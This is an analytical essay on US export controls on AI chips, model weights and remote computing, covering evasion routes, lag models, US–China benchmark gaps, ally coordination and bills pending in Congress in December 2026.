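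Military defence in depth is also meant to slow an attack rather than stop it at the first line. The commander expects the enemy to break through, and gives up ground so that the attack loses momentum while reserves move into position. At Kursk in 1943, the Red Army wore down a German offensive with several prepared lines, then counter-attacked and pushed the front hundreds of miles west. Without the counter-attack, the lines would only have delayed the German advance.

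### Can anyone respond in time?

Designers of physical security for vaults and nuclear sites follow the rule that delay protects only if, after detection, the intruder still needs more time than the guards need to respond. Suppose an intruder needs two minutes to cut a fence, three to break down a door and five to open a vault, and guards take six minutes to arrive. If a sensor detects the hole in the fence, the intruder still has eight minutes of work left and the guards arrive in time. If the only alarm is on the vault, it goes off with five minutes left and they arrive too late. The total delay is ten minutes in both cases. With the alarm on the vault, a second fence would add delay but no protection, while a vault that took two minutes longer to open would give the guards enough time.

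A long training run on rented chips leaves time to respond. If a run takes 100 days, and the data centre reviews its tenants every 30 days and needs ten more to close an account, the data centre can stop the run with at least 60 days to go. The same reviews would come too late to stop a distiller whose student model trains in a few hours. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) recommends renting computing power to foreign customers instead of selling them chips, partly because an American cloud provider can watch for large training runs and turn customers away.

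| Layer | Likely first sign of a breach | What a response can still stop | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Missing or fake servers | Later shipments | Use of chips already delivered |
| Remote computing | Records of use or ownership | The rest of a training run | Copies of weights already sent home |
| Model weights | Unusual outbound traffic | A copy still in progress | A finished copy |
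| Data and outputs | Coordinated accounts | Further questions | Training on saved answers |
| People | Large downloads or an undeclared job | Further disclosures | What a new employer has already learned |

Responses in the chip layer have been slow. In the Super Micro case, the manufacturer's audit came about three months after hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers had left for China. BIS blacklisted Megaspeed 17 months after inspecting it. A late response can still protect future shipments, but it can't protect weights that a thief has already copied.

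The vault rule, that delay helps only if someone responds, was made for things that keep their value, such as gold or plutonium. AI know-how loses value quickly, so delay can help even when nobody responds. For example, DeepMind reportedly puts some departing researchers on a year of paid leave, so what they know is less valuable by the time they start a new job.

### How much time does a leak cost?

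A simple model turns a leak of computing power into lost time. Suppose that the computing power of frontier developers grows *g*-fold each year, and that a barred company always has a fraction *f* of it. The company has today what the frontier developers had *L* years ago, so *f* = *g*⁻ᴸ, and its lag in years is:

L = ln(1/f) ÷ ln(g)

Frontier computing power grows fourfold a year in the middle column below and doubles each year in the last column. Both rates are illustrative assumptions.

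| Barred company's share of frontier computing power | Lag if g = 4 | Lag if g = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 years | 1 year |
| 1/4 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 1/8 | 1.5 years | 3 years |
| 1/100 | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 1/1,000 | 5 years | 10 years |

With *g* = 4, a leak that raises the company's share from 1/8 to 1/4 cuts its lag from 1.5 years to one year. Each further doubling cuts another six months. A leaky chip control can still be useful, since smugglers have to double a company's entire supply to shorten its lag by six months. But even a nearly perfect control, which holds a company to a thousandth of the frontier's computing power, keeps it only five years behind.

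Higher prices cause delay in the same way. A company with a fixed budget that pays double for its chips gets half as many and falls six months behind. If the state doubles the company's budget, the company loses no time and the control only costs the state money.

Stealing the weights of the newest model closes the gap at once, but the gap reopens as the frontier moves, so six months later the stolen model is six months behind. If the thief's own models lag the frontier by 18 months, they take 18 months to catch up with the stolen one, and over that period the thief's lag averages nine months instead of 18. Doubling the thief's chip supply cuts the lag by six months for as long as the extra chips keep coming, so it takes two and a quarter years to produce the same total reduction as one theft. A thief who can steal the newest weights every six months is never more than six months behind,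 whatever happens to its chip supply.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out improvements in methods. James Sanders, a researcher at CNAS, told The Cipher Brief that building the most advanced AI takes more and more computing power, even as the amount needed to reach any given level falls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any other transformative technology did.

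Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, and both sides have them. Frontier developers' effective computing power then grows twelvefold a year instead of fourfold. A company with an eighth as much lags by ln(8) ÷ ln(12) = 0.84 years, or ten months, instead of 18 months. The lag is shorter, though the company's share is unchanged, because the frontier passed its level more recently.

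A company with better methods than its rivals also raises its effective share. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, Osmonbekov (2026) attributes part of China's recent progress to such efficiency. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, warned in The Cipher Brief that efficiency cannot replace raw computing power at the frontier, where developers need both.

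Domestic chips also raise a barred company's share, but slowly so far. AI Frontiers put Huawei's 2025 production at 805,000 AI chips, far short of Chinese demand. Huawei plans no chip that matches Nvidia's H200 before the last quarter of 2027, more than three years after the H200 went on sale.

Finally, the formula treats all computing power as if it went into training, but companies also need it to serve customers. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) reports that in November 2026 DeepSeek began cutting off long conversations and capping daily use for people who don't pay, to save computing power. A chip shortage can therefore reduce how many people use a company's best model without making the model worse.

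### How far behind are Chinese models?

Some sources measure the gap between American and Chinese AI in months. Epoch AI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimate how long ago an American model reached the level of the best Chinese one. Other sources compare scores. Caixin Global (2026) reports a percentage from Stanford University's AI Index, and The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports one from the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, uses points on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

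| Period | Source | Models compared | China's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to late 2025 | Epoch AI | Best models of each country | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| April 2026 | Caixin Global | Best models of each country | 2.7% |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | The Next Web | Best models of each country | 6%, down from 10–15% over the previous year |
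| December 2026 | Huxiu | MiniMax-M4 and Claude Fable 5.2 | 18 points, up from 4 in January |

CAISI assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, choosing the values that best fit the results on the assumption that a model solves a task with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ)). On DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. CAISI's selection includes private tests, which are harder for a developer to prepare for. V4 Pro scored 97% on one mathematics competition, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 44% against 78% on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language.

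A lag of a few months can be a large difference in ability. By CAISI's scores, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. Percentages can make a gap look small. Rogelberg (2026) reports that Stanford found the gap shrinking in scores from Arena, a site that rates models by users' votes between pairs of answers. Arena's scale has no natural zero, so adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the percentage gap without changing any model.

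The gap also varies by skill. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found the June model about as capable overall as an American model from December 2025, and about as good at hacking as one from February 2026. That suggests a lag of roughly six months overall and four months in hacking.

The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that models are released at intervals and rarely have equal scores. An analyst can match a Chinese model to the next American model above it or the next one below, or fit a smooth line through all of them, and each choice gives a different lag. The tests also change. Artificial Analysis now gives more weight to private questions and complex agent tasks, which probably explains part of the gap's growth from 4 points to 18. But Huxiu also reports that the gap grew from 12 points to 18 in little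 more than a month, as the best American score rose seven points and the best Chinese score rose one point.

None of these measures isolates the effect of one control. Epoch AI's series begins in 2023, after the first chip controls, so it has no earlier period to compare with, and Chinese companies were smuggling and renting chips and distilling models while it ran. The lag formula can't isolate the effect either. Judging by Anthropic's spending on computing, Z.ai had at most a tenth of a frontier developer's computing supply in 2025. With *g* = 4, the formula gives a lag of 20 months for a share of 1/10, but GLM-5.2 was only about six months behind. Shared improvements in methods, at the invented rate used above, would reduce the 20 months to 11. Distillation and Z.ai's own efficiency might explain some of the remaining difference.

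### Do the controls buy time or backfire?

Rasser argues that no export control regime is leak-proof and that the aim should be to make evasion "costly, risky, and limited in scale". Sanders thinks chip controls impose a large extra cost on China even at the current level of smuggling, and that requiring chips to verify their location could make smuggling negligible if the government had the will to do it. Neither expects China to depend on Western chips forever, and both see the years before it stops as the benefit of the controls.

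The White House has also treated leaks as a reason to repair the controls. Its economic adviser Kevin Hassett said on November 29, 2026, that Washington would tighten them if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*).

Graylin and Rosenwasser reply that three years of tightening controls on chips and chipmaking machines opened no lasting gap, and that the gap narrowed. They suggest the controls may have hastened this by pushing China to build a cheaper, open and self-sufficient set of AI technologies and give it away. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think, for example, both build on Alibaba's Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that Beijing steered its own developers away from H200s, even though the chips outperformed domestic alternatives.

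The narrowing gap is weak evidence that the controls failed, because it might have narrowed faster without them. China's push for self-sufficiency also predates them. The Cipher Brief cites an industry estimate of well over $150 billion in state support for Chinese semiconductors between 2014 and 2030, a programme that began eight years before the first chip controls. But it also reports that Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment rose by more than 53% in early 2025 while overall chip investment fell slightly. That fits the critics' claim that China invests more in technologies whose supply the controls threaten.

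Both sides could be right about different periods. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) say that tighter controls reduce China's access to chips in the short term and so strengthen its incentive to make its own. Suppose controls cut a country's share of frontier computing power from 1/2 to 1/8, but its extra effort makes its supply grow fivefold a year while the frontier's grows fourfold. Its lag rises from six months to 18, falls to 12 after about three years, and is back to six after about six years. After that, the country is closer to the frontier than it would have been without the controls.

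The disagreement is therefore partly about which years matter most. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, as central to the debate over controls. If that process soon lets the leader widen its lead, a delay that shrinks over six years could justify facing a stronger rival later. If AI spreads more like electricity, as Graylin and Rosenwasser expect, success will depend on how widely and safely each country uses it, and a temporary lead matters less.

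The first signs since November 2026 fit the case for using controls to gain time. Tencent said its next model would be late, and Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes the American lead as growing to nine months, from three to six. He credits simultaneous moves against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation, so even if he is right, nobody can yet say how much each contributed. Nine months would also be only slightly longer than the lead CAISI measured in the spring.

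### When is delay not enough?

A lead of several months is useful in a contest between companies or armies, where each side's position depends on the other's strength. It is much less useful when one person can do the harm with a model that has reached a fixed level of ability, because a model well behind the frontier can still be past that level.

In July 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. If its true success rate is one in ten and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 22 attempts has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

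The simulated network was easier to attack than most real targets. Nobody was defending it, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the designers had deliberately left a way through. The testers concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in. Even so, Moonshot was about to publish the weights, and after that nobody could withdraw the ability.

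Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model may therefore be free to download about four months later. Under the vault rule, the developer's own tests provide the detection, the four months are the remaining delay, and the response is whatever makes the ability less harmful. A browser maker can often repair a flaw within weeks, but hospitals and water utilities may run old software for years, and even the fastest Covid-19 vaccines took most of a year to go from a published genome to approval. For threats that take this long to counter, a government needs either denial, which an open release ends, or defences prepared before the ability appears.

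The time gained against a rival state also has to be long enough for its purpose. Rasser would use it to extend the American lead, build more resilient supply chains, strengthen alliances with the main chipmaking countries and influence how the world governs AI. A new chip factory usually takes several years to build and bring into production. A government that wants its controls to lead to a new factory has to keep them working that long, even if they never put China more than eight or nine months behind.

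## Is it better to strengthen the weakest control or to add another?

A government with a limited budget can tighten a control it already has or create a new one. The better choice depends on whether evaders must pass the controls one after another or can choose between them.

### Several barriers on one route

An evader's chance of success on a single route is the product of the chances of passing each barrier, so cutting any one of those chances by 10% cuts the product by 10%. If three barriers let through 50%, 20% and 5% of attempts, 0.5% pass all three, and halving any one of the rates reduces that to 0.25%. The defender should therefore improve the barrier whose rate costs least to halve. That will often be the weakest barrier, because crude gaps tend to be cheap to fix, but some barriers are weak because they are hard to improve.

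Comparing percentage points can easily mislead. Cutting the chance of getting past the weakest barrier by four points, from 50% to 46%, reduces the chance of getting past every barrier by 8%, while cutting four points from the strongest, from 5% to 1%, reduces it by 80%.

Adding a barrier that stops half of the evaders who get past all the others reduces successful evasion as much as halving the share who get past an existing one. But if the new barrier checks the same documents as an earlier one and stops only a tenth of those evaders, it reduces successful evasion by 10%, however well it performs when tested alone.

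### Several routes to choose from

Suppose an evader can choose between three routes that cost 10, 14 and 30 units, and each unit the defender spends on a route raises its cost by one unit. The defender should spend the first 4 units on the cheapest route, because that is the one the evader would use. After that, two routes cost 14. Raising the cost of only one achieves nothing, because the evader would use the other, so the defender has to spend on both to gain anything more.

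| Defender's spending (illustrative) | Evader's lowest cost if the defender spends well | Evader's lowest cost if it all goes on the first route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 14 | 14 |
| 10 | 17 | 14 |
| 20 | 22 | 14 |
| 36 | 30 | 14 |
| 39 | 31 | 14 |

Once the defender has spent 36 units, all three routes cost the same and each gain costs three units.

Adding a barrier that every route must pass can work better than strengthening routes separately. Suppose the barrier costs the defender 1.5 units for each unit it adds to the evader's cost. Strengthening the cheapest route is the better choice at first, because the same gain costs only one unit there. Once two routes are tied, both must be strengthened, so the gain costs two units and the barrier becomes the better choice. With a budget of 20, the best plan is to spend 4 on the first route and 16 on the barrier, which raises the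 evader's cost to about 24.7. Spending everything on the barrier raises it to 23.3, and spending everything on separate routes raises it to 22.

In reality the defender doesn't know these costs, and closing a route pushes some evaders onto others. Criminologists call this displacement and have found that it is usually incomplete. In 2009 Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of crime-prevention projects and found displacement in 26% of the observations, and a fall in crime outside the target area about as often. But displacement is probably greater among chip buyers, because a burglar who finds a locked door can give up for the night, while an AI company can't do business without chips. Switching routes also takes time, since a company that loses its rented chips may need months to find smugglers who can supply as many.

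### The laxest ally

Allied governments face a similar problem when each controls a different route. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described it in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) with a fable about a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each citizen owns a wedge of land and builds the sea wall along its edge. The sea comes in over the lowest wall and floods everyone, so that wall determines how well the whole island is protected. Hirshleifer found that people shirk less in this situation than when contributions add up, because nobody else's wall can make up for a low one, although nobody gains by building higher than the lowest wall.

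Hal Varian applied the idea to computer security in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004). If security depends on the parties' combined effort, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does the work and the others free ride, whereas if security depends on the weakest link, the party with the lowest ratio sets the level of security for everyone.

In a simple model, each ally values full protection at *v* and pays *c* per unit of effort, and the group's chance of containing the technology is 1 − e⁻ˣ, where *x* is the lowest effort any ally makes. Each ally wants to stop when protection reaches 1 − c/v. If v/c is 20, 8 and 3 for three allies, they would choose 95%, 88% and 67%, but all of them get 67% because the lowest effort sets the group's protection. The strictest ally cannot raise that by working harder at home, but if it paid half of the laxest ally's costs, that ally's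 v/c would double to 6 and protection would rise to 83%.

An ally in this model may be lax because it sees less danger in China or loses more trade, not because it is cheating. For example, the Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines print the patterns on chips. ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China, and the United States would bear little of the loss if those sales were restricted.

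Coordination is also harder in large groups. In 1990 the economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil paid students according to the lowest effort that anyone in their group chose. In groups of 14 to 16, the lowest choice soon fell to the bottom of the scale, while most pairs who kept the same partner settled at the top. The leading makers of chipmaking machines are in three countries (the United States, the Netherlands and Japan), so an agreement among those three can cover them, but many more countries can host data centres.

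During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom. But in the early 1980s, the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine got a Japanese licence by misdescribing advanced milling machines, then sold them to the Soviet Union, which could use them to make quieter submarine propellers. After the sale became public in 1987, Congress barred imports from the company for three years and American pressure led Japan to raise its penalties, but the Soviet Union already had the machines.

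The weakest-link model fits technology that a buyer needs to obtain only once. With chips, each leak adds to a total, so an ally with strict controls reduces that total even if another ally does nothing.

### Waiting to see where evaders go

Leaving a known gap open can be rational. In *The Iterated Weakest Link* (2009), Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore model a defender who doesn't know which of several possible attacks is cheapest. The attacker knows, so each attack shows the defender the weakest point. The defender can pay in advance for many defences, some of which will prove useless, or wait and fix only the points that attackers use. Waiting works better when the defender is very uncertain and late repairs cost little more than early ones.

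Suppose officials suspect five gaps, each of which costs 3 units to close, but evaders can use only two. Closing all five at the start costs 15 units. The alternative is to wait and close only the gaps that evaders use, each of which does one unit of damage a month while open. If officials close both after two months, the total is 2 × (2 + 3) = 10, so waiting is better. If they take 17 months, as BIS did between inspecting Megaspeed and blacklisting it, the total is 2 × (17 + 3) = 40. The two approaches break even at four and a half months.

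Nobody knew in 2022 which routes Chinese companies would use, so this reasoning can excuse some early gaps in the chip controls, but not leaving them open for years after reporters had described the smuggling and the rentals. It also fails for model weights, because tightening security after the first theft can't protect the weights already stolen.

### What Congress is considering

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, 2026, the chairman, Tim Scott, said companies get round the chip controls through smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Congress has a bill for each of these routes, and another for the machines that make chips.

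Three of the bills were due to pass as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senate leaders added them to their draft in July. Scott gave the last approval the plan needed just before the hearing, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) describes this as the first sign of his support. Five days later, on December 8, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the bill on chipmaking machines might be delayed until the next year. The House text of the defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has the same date, and none of the chip bills had become law by then.

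Late changes to legislation are common. In December 2025, congressional leaders kept the GAIN AI Act out of that year's defence bill (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill*, 2025). The act would have given American customers priority access to advanced chips.

| Proposal | Route it narrows | Who bears the cost | Where evaders may go instead | Status on December 8, 2026 |
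|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Renting, including in American data centres | Cloud companies and their customers | Smuggled chips; middlemen | Passed the House in January; pending in the Senate |
| AI Overwatch Act | Licensed sales of the best chips | Nvidia and its rivals | Smuggled or rented chips | Approved by leaders for the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Smuggling | Chipmakers and data centres | Renting; chips sold earlier | Approved by leaders for the defence bill |
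| MATCH Act | China's own chip production | ASML, Tokyo Electron and their governments | Chinese machines; stockpiles | Approved by leaders, but may slip to 2027 |
| More BIS staff | Smuggling and renting | Taxpayers | Countries with few inspections | Depends on each year's budget |
| Stronger weight security | Theft | AI companies | Distillation; open-weight models | Mostly voluntary |
| Customer checks by cloud and AI companies | Renting, distillation and proxies | The companies and honest customers | The least careful provider | Required for large rentals abroad; otherwise mostly voluntary |

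#### Remote Access Security Act

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access*, 2026). Two Republicans and two Democrats had introduced the Senate version a month earlier (U.S. Senate, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2025), and it went to the Banking Committee. The AI Overwatch Act also contains wording against remote access by Chinese companies.

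The bill would let BIS license remote use and punish violations, but Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) describes it as authorising restrictions, so BIS would still have to write them. The bill would also remove the doubt about BIS's power over cloud contracts and close the gap for data centres in the United States. That gap matters more than it did in January because the November rule has made the foreign alternative harder to use.

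How much of the remote-access gap the bill closes will depend on its definitions. The House text covers negligent as well as deliberate access over a network, according to the Congressional Record (2026). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* warns that the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly and recommends a broader definition. If BIS can regulate one kind of cloud contract but not another, lawyers can rewrite contracts to avoid the rule much faster than smugglers can set up a new shipping route.

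#### Chip Security Act

This bill would require sellers to equip exported AI chips with a way to detect diversion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the December hearing that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

The strictest option requires a chip to answer coded messages from a server in a known place. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing would need at least 45 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, about 4,500 kilometres away. The method is weaker near borders. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a chip that answers a Hanoi server within 2 milliseconds could still be in China.

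The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment. On November 30 it announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits.

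The bill would let the Commerce Department accept company statements or periodic inspections instead of location messages. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a buyer who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. The Super Micro case, in which the group allegedly showed inspectors replica servers, supports that objection. The version Rehman examined also gives the department up to a year to impose its first requirements, and a mechanism added to new exports wouldn't affect chips already in China.

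Even a perfect location check would not stop a customer in Beijing from renting a chip in Johor. Rental controls, in turn, don't stop a data centre from selling its chips to a smuggler. Once the easiest route is closed, further progress requires tightening controls on two routes at once, so passing the Chip Security Act together with the remote-access wording would achieve more than passing either alone. Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* makes the supporters' case for the three defence-bill measures as a package.

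#### MATCH Act and AI Overwatch Act

Controls on smuggling and rental don't stop China from making its own AI chips. The MATCH Act would address this by restricting the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026) says the bill targets immersion deep-ultraviolet machines, which print finer patterns by shining light through a layer of water. Partner countries would have 150 days to align their own controls.

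These machines need regular repairs and parts, so restricting servicing can affect those already in Chinese factories. But negotiators softened the restriction from a ban to a requirement for American permission.

The 150 days could encourage stockpiling. After the United States restricted chipmaking equipment in October 2022, the Netherlands took almost a year to bring matching licence rules into force. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 49% in the first quarter of 2024. Some of those machines were older orders, and many were for ordinary chips, but buyers had reason to stock up. The law's main effect would come later, as stockpiled machines wear out and Chinese developers need chips that those machines can't make.

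The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. BIS doesn't currently approve Blackwell sales, so the ban would have little effect on supply at first, but while it lasted it would prevent the administration from offering those chips in a deal with Beijing.

### Controls that need no new law

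More inspectors would strengthen the controls on two routes at once. Suppose an overseas officer costs $500,000 a year, including travel and support, and makes 100 visits. A hundred more officers would cost $50 million a year and make 10,000 visits, about nine times as many as the 11 officers counted in 2024 could make at that rate. The same money would buy 125 AI servers at $400,000 each. If the extra visits stopped even one large order from being diverted, they would deny China far more hardware than that. The officers would still need permission to enter each site, and they would make fewer visits in the first year because training takes time.

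The case for stronger weight security depends on a different evader, the intelligence service that needs only a few chips. If theft becomes harder, the service may instead use an open-weight model, which would be weaker, or recruit an insider, which carries a greater risk of exposure. Stronger security also slows developers' research, since engineers have to wait for approvals and work with less access.

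Customer checks come closest to a common barrier outside the chip layer, because a company that rents chips, distils a model or uses it through a proxy has to open an account with somebody. But the checks have the weakness Hirshleifer described, since an evader needs only one careless provider. Strict providers also lose customers to careless ones, so voluntary checks will tend to be weaker than providers would accept if all of them had to comply.

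### The November 2026 rule as a test

BIS's rule of November 2026 followed the advice about structure, perhaps unintentionally. It dropped the licence for model weights, which BIS had never enforced, and added a control on large foreign rentals. The number of layers stayed the same, but the new control placed a burden on a route that may have supplied 14% to 20% of China's AI computing power.

The rule's effects will show how strong displacement is. If rentals end and companies turn to smugglers, smuggled chips should sell for more than the usual 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If the price barely moves and Chinese companies keep as much computing power as before, they are probably still renting, through middlemen or from several sites below the threshold. Nvidia's clampdown on shipments to Southeast Asia will make a price rise harder to interpret, because it also makes smuggled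 chips scarcer. The first date to watch is February 17, 2027, when existing data centres will need licences to keep serving large Chinese customers.

### What stricter controls cost

Honest companies pay most of the cost of compliance. Because of the November rule, Morrison Foerster advises data centres, cloud companies, chip designers, foundries and firms that assemble and test chips to review their customer checks, contracts and supply chains. If checking one buyer takes $50,000 of legal work, that adds about 0.01% to an order for 1,000 servers at $400,000 each, but 1.25% to an order for ten. These costs are small relative to the price of the hardware, but they favour large firms. A threshold like the one in the November rule exempts the smallest rentals but leaves a gap.

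Lost sales vary more between proposals. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in China last quarter from less advanced chips, but the AI Overwatch Act would ban only chips that Nvidia already cannot sell there. As long as AI chips are scarce, other customers will buy what China doesn't. ASML has more to lose, because the MATCH Act would restrict sales that are legal today. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales were at risk, assuming the law would bar servicing altogether.

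That helps to explain the Dutch response. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government called the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners, and *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (IO+, 2026) reports that it cited both sovereignty and economic risk. Beijing also called the three bills a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Supporters can answer that without pressure the laxest ally sets the standard, as happened in the Toshiba case. Varian's model suggests that paying part of an ally's costs would work as well as a threat, and it would do less harm to the next negotiation. The bill's reported terms include no compensation for ASML or the Dutch government.

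A new control's least visible drawback is false confidence. Suppose officials approve 100 risky sales a year, and a new location check then cuts diversion from them by 40%. If the check makes officials comfortable enough to approve 200, diversion ends up 20% higher than before the check, because there are twice as many sales and the diversion rate is 60% of what it was. Officials can avoid this by keeping approvals at their old level until testers posing as smugglers have tried to beat the check and BIS knows how many succeeded.
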